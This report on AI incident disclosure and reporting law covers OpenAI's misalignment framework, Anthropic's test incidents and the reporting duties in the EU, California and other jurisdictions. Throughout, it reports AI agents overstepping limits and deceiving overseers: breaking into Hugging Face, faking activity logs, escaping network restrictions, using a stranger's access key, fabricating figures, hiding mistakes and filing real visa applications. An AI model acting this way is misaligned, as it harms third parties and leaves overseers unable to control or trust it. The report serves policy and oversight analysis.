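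OpenAI is also training the models themselves to stop or ask for help when a task is broken or impossible, to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents, and to stay within their original task. The first measure follows from the finding about the 198 unsolved tasks. However, a model rewarded for declaring a task impossible might do so too readily, much as Cursor's coding model learned to ask questions to avoid risky work when nothing penalised it for doing so.

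OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks, according to the newsletter thezvi. The newsletter also quotes a report by the journalist Alex Heath that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told him the unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". The company also moved staff to security and safety work. When it published its findings on 26 August, its largest planned run was still on hold while it carried out smaller-scale training and tests. OpenAI was responding to the growing abilities of Astra, its next major model, as well as to the break-in, so the pause does not show how it would respond to an incident alone.

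OpenAI remains the main judge of whether it follows its own rules. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports that in February 2026, safety experts claimed OpenAI had skipped safeguards that its policy for dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, required for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. The agents in the Hugging Face break-in reportedly worked independently for days, so Fortune suggests they would meet the condition. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

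### Anthropic's test incidents

Anthropic similarly disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests, some dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). One model had also published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

The Indian Express reports that several developers, including Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, disclosed such incidents months after they happened. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in ten days after it began, but Hugging Face had already announced the attack by then, so OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent for long. A long delay can mean that a company concealed an incident or failed to notice it. Outsiders can tell which only if the company publishes both when the incident happened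 and when it was discovered.

The two companies' problems also need partly different fixes. A badly configured test needs better checks before it starts, so that an agent doesn't attack a real target it has mistaken for a practice one. But OpenAI's agents had got around restrictions that were working, and some recognised in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task.

In mid-August, Anthropic argued that it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios. But the company disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August, that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Halting such tests has a drawback, because developers use them to find out what a criminal could do with a model.

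### OpenAI's disclosure framework

The Hugging Face break-in had an obvious victim who could speak publicly. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective described a case that had gone unreported. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that they had found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years.

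OpenAI had known about this and decided not to disclose it, according to a Reuters report carried by The Standard (2026). The company said the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It then promised criteria for cases that fall short of a security breach. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* quotes a statement from the company conceding that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents.

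OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* followed on 16 September. OpenAI uses *misalignment* to mean behaviour that conflicts with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Any employee can flag a possible case and ask the company to publish it. Safety and alignment teams then work out what happened, what remains unclear and whether it affected anyone outside the company, and decide whether to disclose the case.

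Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks:

- **Ready for disclosure:** cases that need little further investigation, which OpenAI aims to publish within six business days.
- **Minor investigation:** cases that need more technical review, which it aims to publish within 12 business days.
- **Large investigation:** complex cases, such as those that may require OpenAI to notify another company, with no fixed deadline.

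OpenAI says the Hugging Face break-in would have gone into the third track, so the most serious cases have the weakest time limit. Complex investigations take longer, but a company can publish a short notice before it has finished, as OpenAI did on 21 July. The framework also lets OpenAI publish cases it has not fully explained or corrected, which should reduce delay. Previously, the company often waited until it had several cases for one report or added them to the documentation for a new model. TheWrap's *OpenAI Shares 6 'Concerning' Incidents Involving Its AI Models* quotes OpenAI's admission that its disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal".

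The criteria leave much to judgment. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* quotes OpenAI as saying that published examples may help other developers find problems, reveal weak safeguards or challenge assumptions about how models behave. The framework does not oblige OpenAI to publish every odd output, and the company plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators. Under the current version, an employee could raise the wiki case more easily, but the company could still decide not to publish it.

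### The first six reports

OpenAI published six cases with the framework:

- An unreleased model wrote instructions to itself in the summaries it used to continue long tasks, telling itself to ignore its normal limits. OpenAI discovered this on 9 August and identified 27 affected summaries.
- During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, some copies of the model wrote notes to themselves about hiding mistakes from the user. OpenAI discovered this on 9 July.
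- A model that was looking for a California county's earnings figures used someone else's access key, which it had found online. It still could not get the figures, so it made them up and presented them as real.
- A model correctly answered a question about large lakes using its own code. When the user asked for a source, it uploaded a file to the internet and cited that, without telling the user.
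- Agents used a software repository as a message board.
- Agents whose task allowed only local files shared their work through a public file-hosting website.

None of these cases is nearly as serious as the break-in at Hugging Face, but several involve the same behavior on a smaller scale, such as using a stranger's access key or improvising a message board. They are near misses in the sense used earlier, and a developer that had taken such cases seriously in May might have prevented the events of July.

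The dates also suggest that detection was slow. OpenAI said it had observed the cases in the previous six months, but The Standard reports that the earliest case was from October 2025. The Indian Express describes that case as a model uploading a file to cite it. If this is the lake case, which Financial Express lists as discovered on 25 May 2026, it went unnoticed for about seven months.

OpenAI warns that the reports describe individual cases and do not show how often its models misbehave. It also says they are neither a complete list nor representative of the full range of severity. Twenty-seven altered summaries would be alarming among 1,000 and much less so among ten million, but OpenAI gives no total for comparison. The company could publish how many records its monitors checked, how many they flagged and how many of those flags were correct.

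A second criticism concerns the cases that OpenAI did not choose to publish. The Standard notes that the company acknowledged some incidents only after others had made them public, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a public store of software packages. GovAI notes that, across the industry, the public has learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government testers and companies that agents had broken into, as well as from developers. Outsiders can catch only the cases that leave traces outside the developer's computers, so the public depends on the developer's willingness to report the rest.

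### Have the corrections worked?

The repair of 5 July failed within days. The evidence on the later changes is mixed.

OpenAI found the self-written instructions itself in August and published the case about five weeks later. The company reports that the released version of GPT-6 Astra has not done the same thing. This is a good sign for its monitoring, but it is weak evidence of whether OpenAI can now keep agents off the internet.

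In *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run had got past network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI had promised in August to strengthen this kind of barrier. It stopped the run, and by 25 September it had announced that it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to cases during the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. On 28 September, Reuters carried a report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

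OpenAI therefore seems to have become better at stopping misbehaving models than at containing them. Less than a week passed between the September incident and the announcement, compared with about eight weeks between the first sightings of the message board and the disclosure of 21 July. One case cannot establish a trend, and the September agent may have been easier to deal with because it did much less damage. Counting incidents would not show whether OpenAI has improved either, because a company that monitors more of its tests will discover more misbehaviour even if its models are improving.

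### Warning other developers

If one developer's agents learn to leave each other messages, other developers' agents may do the same. METR notes that improvised message boards have also appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents. OpenAI's staff first saw such a board in late May. A short warning to other developers then could have prompted them to search their own records, whatever OpenAI did itself.

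After the break-in, OpenAI presented its findings at Black Hat, a security conference, on 5 August, and published the technical report three weeks later. Developers can also share information privately through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The Forum announced in 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Companies may be more candid in private, particularly about a weakness they have not yet fixed, but outsiders cannot check what they share or how quickly. The agreement also does not cover developers outside the Forum.

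A software flaw is easier to report than a pattern of model behaviour. OpenAI told JFrog about the first weakness in the software store within a day of taking the store offline, because security teams have long-established practices for reporting flaws. Nobody had an equivalent practice for telling another developer that agents had started cooperating without permission. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI hopes its framework will be a first step towards an industry standard and is also working on ways to report such cases to the US government.

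### Employees who speak up

All of this depends on employees who notice problems and are willing to report them. OpenAI's framework lets any employee raise a case, but ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* points out that technical staff still decide whether to publish it. An employee who disagrees with their decision may have to either drop the matter or go outside the company and risk losing their job or breaking a confidentiality agreement.

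California's frontier AI law, SB 53, prohibits developers from retaliating against employees who warn the authorities or their managers about catastrophic risks. This protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, the most serious events the law recognises. A research engineer who notices agents leaving each other messages might not qualify. The law also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

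Some AI employees speak publicly only after they leave. In September 2026, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned about the dangers of AI. Financial Express reports that several other former AI employees then described their own departures and fears. Their warnings were more about the direction of the industry than about particular failures. A resignation usually comes too late to help with a specific incident, because the person who could explain it no longer has access to the records.

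## What must developers report to governments?

As of December 2026, very few governments legally require AI developers to report incidents. The EU requires it of developers of the most capable models, and California requires it of companies that train models with very large amounts of computing power. A similar requirement takes effect in New York on 1 January 2027. Most measures from other governments, including the US federal government's demands of October 2026, are requests or guidelines, or apply to somebody other than the developer.

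The main binding duties are:

| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No duty to publish |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | National authorities, or the AI Office for some providers | No duty to publish |
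| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | California's Office of Emergency Services | Anonymous totals once a year, from January 2027 |
| California's SB 53, urgent cases | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police | No duty to publish |

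### The EU's serious incidents

Both EU duties depend on the term *serious incident*. Sidhu and colleagues quote the definition: an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to at least one of four harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
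- serious harm to property or the environment

If the customer who mixed bleach with limescale remover on a chatbot's advice became seriously ill, her case would probably count, because the word "indirectly" covers advice that she followed. A near miss, in which she left the room in time, would not count.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to developers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, the Act's category for the most capable models. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, these developers must track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office, along with possible corrective measures. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Commission has published a reporting form and says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

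The Act gives no number of days for this duty. The Commission's Code of Practice for general-purpose models sets staged deadlines, but only for developers that have signed it. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that without a stated period, there is no point at which a company breaches the duty. This is slightly overstated, since the Commission could still call a six-month delay "undue", though it would find it much harder to prove that three weeks was too long.

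The Code also defines near misses, but developers rarely have to report them. A near miss matters under the Code only if the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that it materially undermines the case that the model's systemic risks are acceptable, and the developer makes that judgment itself. Even then, as Schwab and colleagues explain, the AI Office is likely to learn of it fastest through an update to the developer's safety documents.

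Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand documents, obtain access to a model, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) reports that the Commission had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI providers by 1 September.

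Other developers may learn nothing from a report. GovAI notes that the EU rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) adds that reports under Articles 55 and 73 go to different authorities, and that nobody has to combine or publish them.

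### When does Article 73 start?

Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The Act requires the system's *provider*, the organisation that puts it on the market, to file the report. If a company builds a hiring tool on someone else's model, that company must file, not the model's developer.

A provider has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report any other serious incident. The Commission published draft guidance on these reports on 26 September 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*.

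The start date is less clear than the deadlines. In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force, which Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models Gone Rogue* calls the first major amendment to the Act. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that it postponed the duties for some high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and for others to 2 August 2028. Schwab and colleagues nevertheless count Article 73 among the duties already in force. Both can be true if Article 73 applies now but the rules that make a system "high-risk" do not. Providers would then have little to report under Article 73 before December 2027. Companies with products in this category should check the amended text before relying on either date.

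The Omnibus also added Article 75(1a), under which certain providers report directly to the AI Office instead of through national authorities, with the same deadlines.

### California's critical safety incidents

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. The text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later training. Its developer must report four kinds of *critical safety incident*:

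- **Compromised weights:** someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophe:** harm results when a "catastrophic risk" materialises.
- **Loss of control:** someone dies or is injured because of a loss of control of a frontier model.
- **Deception:** a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". This does not count if it happens during an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

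Only deception can be reportable before anyone has come to harm. The law also defines catastrophic risk very narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

1. give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
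2. carry out a cyberattack, or act in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
3. evade the control of its developer or user

The bleach case would not qualify, however ill the customer became, because the chatbot did not escape anyone's control or help to build a weapon or attack anybody. The developer would probably not have to report it even if the same advice injured a hundred people. In the EU, however, one serious injury could be enough to require a report.

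A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. If it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The 24-hour deadline applies only to incidents that are already one of the four kinds. The state's form only has to collect the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Developers can send more information later.

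Members of the public can also report incidents through the same online portal (Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. SB 53 also requires every frontier developer, when it releases a new frontier model, to publish a way for people to contact it, but does not require it to reply.

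"Large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must normally also send the state a quarterly summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This could tell officials about a dangerous model before it is released or causes an incident, but it depends on the developer's own assessment. O'Melveny puts the maximum penalty for large developers at $1 million per violation, enforced by the state's Attorney General.

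Californians cannot use the state's freedom-of-information law to obtain any of these reports. The Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies. The public gets an anonymised annual summary that combines the reports and leaves out trade secrets. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first summary as due on 1 January 2027. Until then, outsiders can hardly tell whether developers have filed any reports. At a hearing in August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

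SB 53 defines a critical safety incident separately for its whistleblower rules. This definition, in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, covers all foundation models and counts property damage, as well as death and injury, when someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights. An employee could therefore be protected for warning about an incident that the company had no duty to report.

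An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage. Sidhu and colleagues report that the final text instead adopts the term and definition in California's SB 53. Any incident that this definition excludes from SB 53 will also fall outside the New York law. Mengesha and colleagues note that the RAISE Act, too, applies to only a handful of developers and does not require the state to publish reports.

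### What the US federal government has asked for

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed visa applications with the US State Department. Hoefer describes the episode in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), an opinion article. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the department's website and submitted 20 incomplete applications in May and August. The department did not process any of them and said that its systems had not been compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

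The White House's new Super Intelligence Force then said that developers "must immediately disclose" incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. At its first formal meeting a few days later, it put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents. The following day, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents.

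The practices are voluntary, and in early November Hoefer said officials were still designing the reporting process. The task force's demand did not come from a statute that sets a deadline or a penalty, although it used the word "must". In September, Mission Local reported that the US still had no comprehensive federal law on AI. A company that ignored the demand would not be missing a statutory deadline, unlike one that missed California's 15-day deadline. It would risk angering the White House, which may be a strong incentive to comply for a company that sells to the government.

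The voluntary practices nevertheless define a reportable event more broadly than either SB 53 or the AI Act. In a *super intelligence control incident*, an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take, and these compromise the controls its operator uses to limit the task or preserve human oversight. Such an incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A *control near-miss* is an event that did not become an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Developers can share both with the three agencies.

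The visa applications look like a control incident under this definition, because the model left its practice environment and used a live government service. They would be very hard to fit under SB 53, since nobody was hurt and a few unprocessed forms do not suggest a catastrophe. They would count under the AI Act only if somebody identified a serious harm.

The federal definition excludes events caused primarily by an outsider directing the agent, for example by hiding hostile instructions in a web page. The agencies treat a control incident as one in which the AI system is the source of the problem, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system or information is the target. The Hugging Face break-in was both kinds of incident. Because the bleach advice was neither, a developer could follow the new practices fully without reporting it to the government.

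Under the practices, a company should also do more than notify officials. It should preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, work out what the agents did, find the root cause and strengthen its controls before restarting. These are sensible responses to the failures at OpenAI.

When a reporting deadline runs from discovery, a developer that monitors its models poorly gets more time to report. In another incident that Anthropic disclosed in October, one of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay of roughly two months. If SB 53 had covered the incident, Anthropic might still have met the deadline, because the 15 days would have started only in late September.

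SB 53 could give a federal guideline legal force. California's Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's reporting rules if it is intended to address catastrophic risk and its reporting standards are at least roughly as strict. A developer that chose to follow the federal document would then violate California law if it failed to comply. A purely optional reporting channel would probably not be strict enough.

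### Twenty jurisdictions without frontier developers

Elsewhere, developers have few binding duties. Schwab and colleagues studied 20 *middle powers*, economically or politically important jurisdictions where no company trains frontier models. They include the EU, the UK, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. The researchers found 27 provisions that impose or recommend some form of incident reporting. Ten of the jurisdictions had none of their own, although EU law covers two of them, France and Germany.

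The study treats a reporting duty as having four parts: someone to report to, an event that triggers the report, a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. Most of the 27 provisions lack at least one of these, and 19 set no consequence. Only three state both a deadline and a consequence. Two of these are from the EU, and the third is a Brazilian rule that requires courts to report problems with generative AI within 72 hours.

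California's SB 53 has imposed a binding duty to report serious AI incidents since January 2026. Schwab and colleagues conclude that no provider outside the EU is under such a duty yet, but their study deliberately excludes China and the US, including US states, so the conclusion holds only for the jurisdictions it covers.

Mengesha and colleagues, by contrast, leave out some jurisdictions. They correctly list California and New York alongside the EU, but say that as of May 2026 no other jurisdiction requires AI-specific incident reports or encourages voluntary ones. Brazil's rule for courts is an exception, and several governments encourage reporting in guidance. Leaving China aside, the two studies suggest that only the EU, California and, from January, New York legally require the developers of the models themselves to report incidents.

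India has five reporting provisions, more than any other jurisdiction in the study outside the EU, but none applies to model developers. Under its 2026 rules for online intermediaries, platforms must report material that involves certain crimes, and those that fail to act lose their legal protection. India's cybersecurity agency asks for reports of AI-assisted attacks within six hours, through a channel it already ran for other cyberattacks.

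India's 2025 AI governance guidelines include plans for a national database of AI incidents, where reporting would carry no threat of a penalty. An expert committee on AI in Indian finance similarly recommended a "tolerant, good-faith approach" to encourage early disclosure. According to the study, India is the only one of the 20 jurisdictions that has deliberately left out penalties. This could make companies more candid, but that can't be tested until the database is running.

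South Korea has binding rules for developers of powerful models, but its main AI law and the accompanying decree do not create a channel for reporting serious incidents. Voluntary guidance from 2026 asks banks and other financial companies to tell their supervisor immediately if an AI incident that could threaten the financial system has occurred or *may* occur. The guidance therefore covers near misses, unlike the EU's binding definition. It has no penalty and does not apply to the developer whose model caused the problem. When the study was written, the Korean government was consulting on a further notice for operators of the most powerful AI, which may close part of this gap.

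A Korean bank may face more pressure to follow its supervisor's guidance than the word "voluntary" implies. Schwab and colleagues point out that a financial supervisor already has regular contact with the firms it regulates, and a bank that ignored the guidance could be questioned about it at the next meeting. A foreign AI developer has no such relationship with the Korean supervisor.

Reporting channels built for other purposes also miss some AI failures. A privacy regulator hears about an incident if personal data leaks, and a financial regulator may hear if a payment system stops. If a chatbot gives thousands of people dangerous medical advice without leaking data or crashing, the incident may fall outside both channels. No provision in the study creates a body to combine reports from different developers and identify faults that several models share.

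The study is a working paper with data up to 30 July 2026. A count of provisions is a poor measure of how much each one matters, because one enforced law can produce more reports than five guidelines. The finding that binding duties on developers are rare depends much less on the count, because it comes from reading what each provision requires and who must do it.

### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face break-in?

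At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. A comparison with the four definitions shows how close it came:

| Kind of incident | What fits | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised weights | Agents gained unauthorised access to other computer systems | Death or bodily injury |
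| Catastrophe | Models carried out a cyberattack and evaded OpenAI's control | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control | OpenAI lost control of its agents | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception | Agents faked some entries in their activity records | Perhaps "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

Two of the four cases depend on whether there was "death or bodily injury", and the catastrophe case depends on the size of the harm. An autonomous attack on another company is exactly the sort of conduct the law describes, but the attack would have had to do vastly more damage to qualify.

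It is less clear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the deception. The law excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer to get around its controls. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* partly attributes the result to this exclusion, saying that it expressly covers the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. But OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, and expected the agents to break into practice targets, not to fake their records or escape from the test. On a narrow reading, the exclusion would therefore not apply, although OpenAI could argue that a test of unrestricted hacking is bound to invite attempts to get around controls.

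The law does not specify how large an increase in risk counts as "materially increased catastrophic risk". The faked entries that METR found were minor, which is a reason to think OpenAI did not have to report them. But the agents had also broken into another company, and a model that hides its actions during a break-in seems more dangerous than one that acts openly. METR published its findings 16 days after the hearing, so California officials may not have known about the faked records when they gave their view.

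A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the break-in. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, but since the break-in they have called for SB 53 to be strengthened. Although the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, OpenAI still faces an investigation announced by California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta.

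OpenAI notified the European Commission, which confirmed on 23 July that it had received the notification, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene "buena colaboración" con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. The confirmation came three days after OpenAI's investigators had connected its agents to the attack, and before the Commission gained its enforcement powers. The law may not have required the notification, since companies can also notify regulators as a precaution.

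Whether the incident was reportable under the EU definition depends on what counts as "serious". Nobody was hurt, and there is no sign that critical infrastructure suffered an irreversible disruption. The strongest argument for reporting is probably that the agents caused serious harm to property when they broke into Hugging Face's servers and took private code. The Act does not require a billion dollars of damage, but it does not say how much damage is serious. If personal data was exposed, that might raise a question of fundamental rights, although Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that Hugging Face found no effect on other customer-facing models, datasets or software packages. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

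Sources also disagree about whether the Act applied. It generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx reports that experts think this exemption puts the incidents outside the Act. A Commission official told Euronews that the Act could apply if a model breaks out of a test and affects the EU market. The case for exemption seems stronger for the unreleased research model than for the commercial GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents also attacked a real company over the internet, although OpenAI had not intended a real-world test.

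The Commission has acted as though it has authority. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks on other companies. According to Hardwareluxx, the Commission considered the companies' voluntary statements inadequate and asked for information on security, outside testing and monitoring. It had not found a breach of the Act or imposed a penalty.

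OpenAI's handling of two other incidents suggests that the definition gives companies a lot of discretion. In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the German wiki that OpenAI's agents had used as a message board between 11 May and 2 July. A Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, would not say when the report arrived. OpenAI had said publicly that this was not a security incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the date matters because the law requires a report without undue delay. If OpenAI filed only after outside researchers exposed the activity in September, the Commission waited at least two months for the report.

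A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had not sent a formal report on the RubyGems intrusion (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. According to the article, the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a developer must report it. The Commission would have to show that this incident was severe enough before it could penalise OpenAI for not filing a report.

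## How should a national reporting system be designed?

The EU's definition of a serious incident left OpenAI a good deal of room to decide what to report. A country that designs its own system has to decide which incidents are severe enough to report, who reports them, who sees the reports and what happens next. The best answers depend on what the country wants the reports for. Engineers who want to learn from mistakes need companies to be candid, but companies have a reason to say as little as possible to a regulator that may punish them.

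### Seven choices and three purposes

Wei and Heim (2025) set out seven design choices in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, after studying nine US industries that include nuclear power, pesticides and dams. The first choice is the system's purpose, for which they compare *learning*, which aims to prevent a repeat, with *accountability*, which makes companies answer for harm. They mention a third purpose, *early warning*, or spotting a danger soon enough to contain it, only in passing, so the table's last column, which covers it, extends their framework.

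| Choice | Learning | Accountability | Early warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports, and to whom | Staff, users and companies, to a body that cannot punish them | Companies and the public, to a regulator | Whoever notices first, to an office that is always on duty |
| Type of incident | Any that teaches something | Breaches of safety or rights that the law defines | Threats that could spread or get worse |
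| How close to harm | Flaws, near misses and harm | Mostly serious harm | Near misses and dangerous conditions |
| Compulsory or voluntary | Usually voluntary | Usually compulsory | Compulsory, within hours |
| Who knows the reporter's name | Nobody, or a few trusted officials | The regulator, and perhaps the public | Officials who may need to call back |
| What happens next | Analysis and shared lessons | Audits, orders and fines | Alerts and containment |

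Wei and Heim found few systems that serve both learning and accountability. If a regulator invites voluntary reports and then fines the companies that send them, the reports will soon stop. Wei and Heim suggest building separate systems for the two purposes. In US aviation, for example, staff send confidential reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines.

Early warning also conflicts with learning, because an incomplete report today may be more useful than a thorough one next month. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) comes closest to a system for early warning. It would legally require incident reports after a model's release so that the government can counter threats to national security. To get both speed and detail for severe incidents, Wei and Heim suggest that the company send a short notice soon after discovery and add its findings later.

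Many proposals for AI skip some of these choices. Wei and Heim checked 30 articles and found only three that addressed all seven. Of the rest, 21 did not cover whether reporters would be anonymous, and 14 left out what would happen after a report arrived.

### Where people complain

People usually complain to whoever sold them the product. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a faulty product told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a government agency 10%. A public website for reporting AI incidents will therefore miss most problems unless deployers also pass on serious complaints.

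Wei and Heim also separate safety, rights and security incidents, because each needs different handling. Details of a security weakness can help attackers, while news of a safety hazard helps other companies avoid it. A complaint about a discriminatory hiring tool should go to someone who knows employment law. The person complaining can't be expected to know which category applies, so it makes sense to have one form and let staff forward the reports. The US Coast Guard already runs a single contact point for pollution, rail accidents and suspicious activity at sea.

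### Compulsory or voluntary reports

Dixon and Frase (2024) argue for mandatory reporting because companies with the most to hide are the least likely to report voluntarily. Their paper, *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, was published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Between 2016 and 2021, the US road-safety regulator investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver-assistance systems. In 2021 it ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving, and it recorded 522 in less than two years. The comparison exaggerates the order's effect, because a regulator doesn't investigate every crash it hears about and more of these cars were on the road. Wei and Heim cite a study of US laws that required companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. Complaints of identity theft fell by about 10%, possibly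 because companies became more careful.

Voluntary reporting can cover kinds of AI failure that nobody has defined yet, which the law cannot compel companies to report. But voluntary systems depend on trust. When US rail officials copied the aviation scheme, only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be keener to join, because the companies compete fiercely and the industry has almost no labour unions, which help to run some of aviation's voluntary programmes.

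Dixon and Frase want a hybrid with three parts:

- compulsory reports of incidents that the law defines
- voluntary reports from organisations about everything else
- citizen reports from the public, journalists and watchdogs

A central authority would set minimum requirements for all three, and individual agencies could then adapt them. Without common requirements, Dixon and Frase expect the same problem as in US healthcare, where states rewrote a shared list of serious events in so many ways that nobody could properly combine the results.

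California's 2025 expert report on frontier AI also recommends a hybrid system, in which developers must report harms and users may. It calls this *adverse event reporting*, a term from medicine. It mainly argues that officials can ask for reports of harm without first listing everything that might cause it, so they can discover harms that nobody predicted. Reports may also reveal a weakness that several companies share and lead them to fix it before it causes an expensive accident.

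The expert report would let developers skip some compulsory reporting if they tested a model sufficiently before release and published a summary. This exemption is hard to justify because the incidents officials most need to hear about are often those that testing missed.

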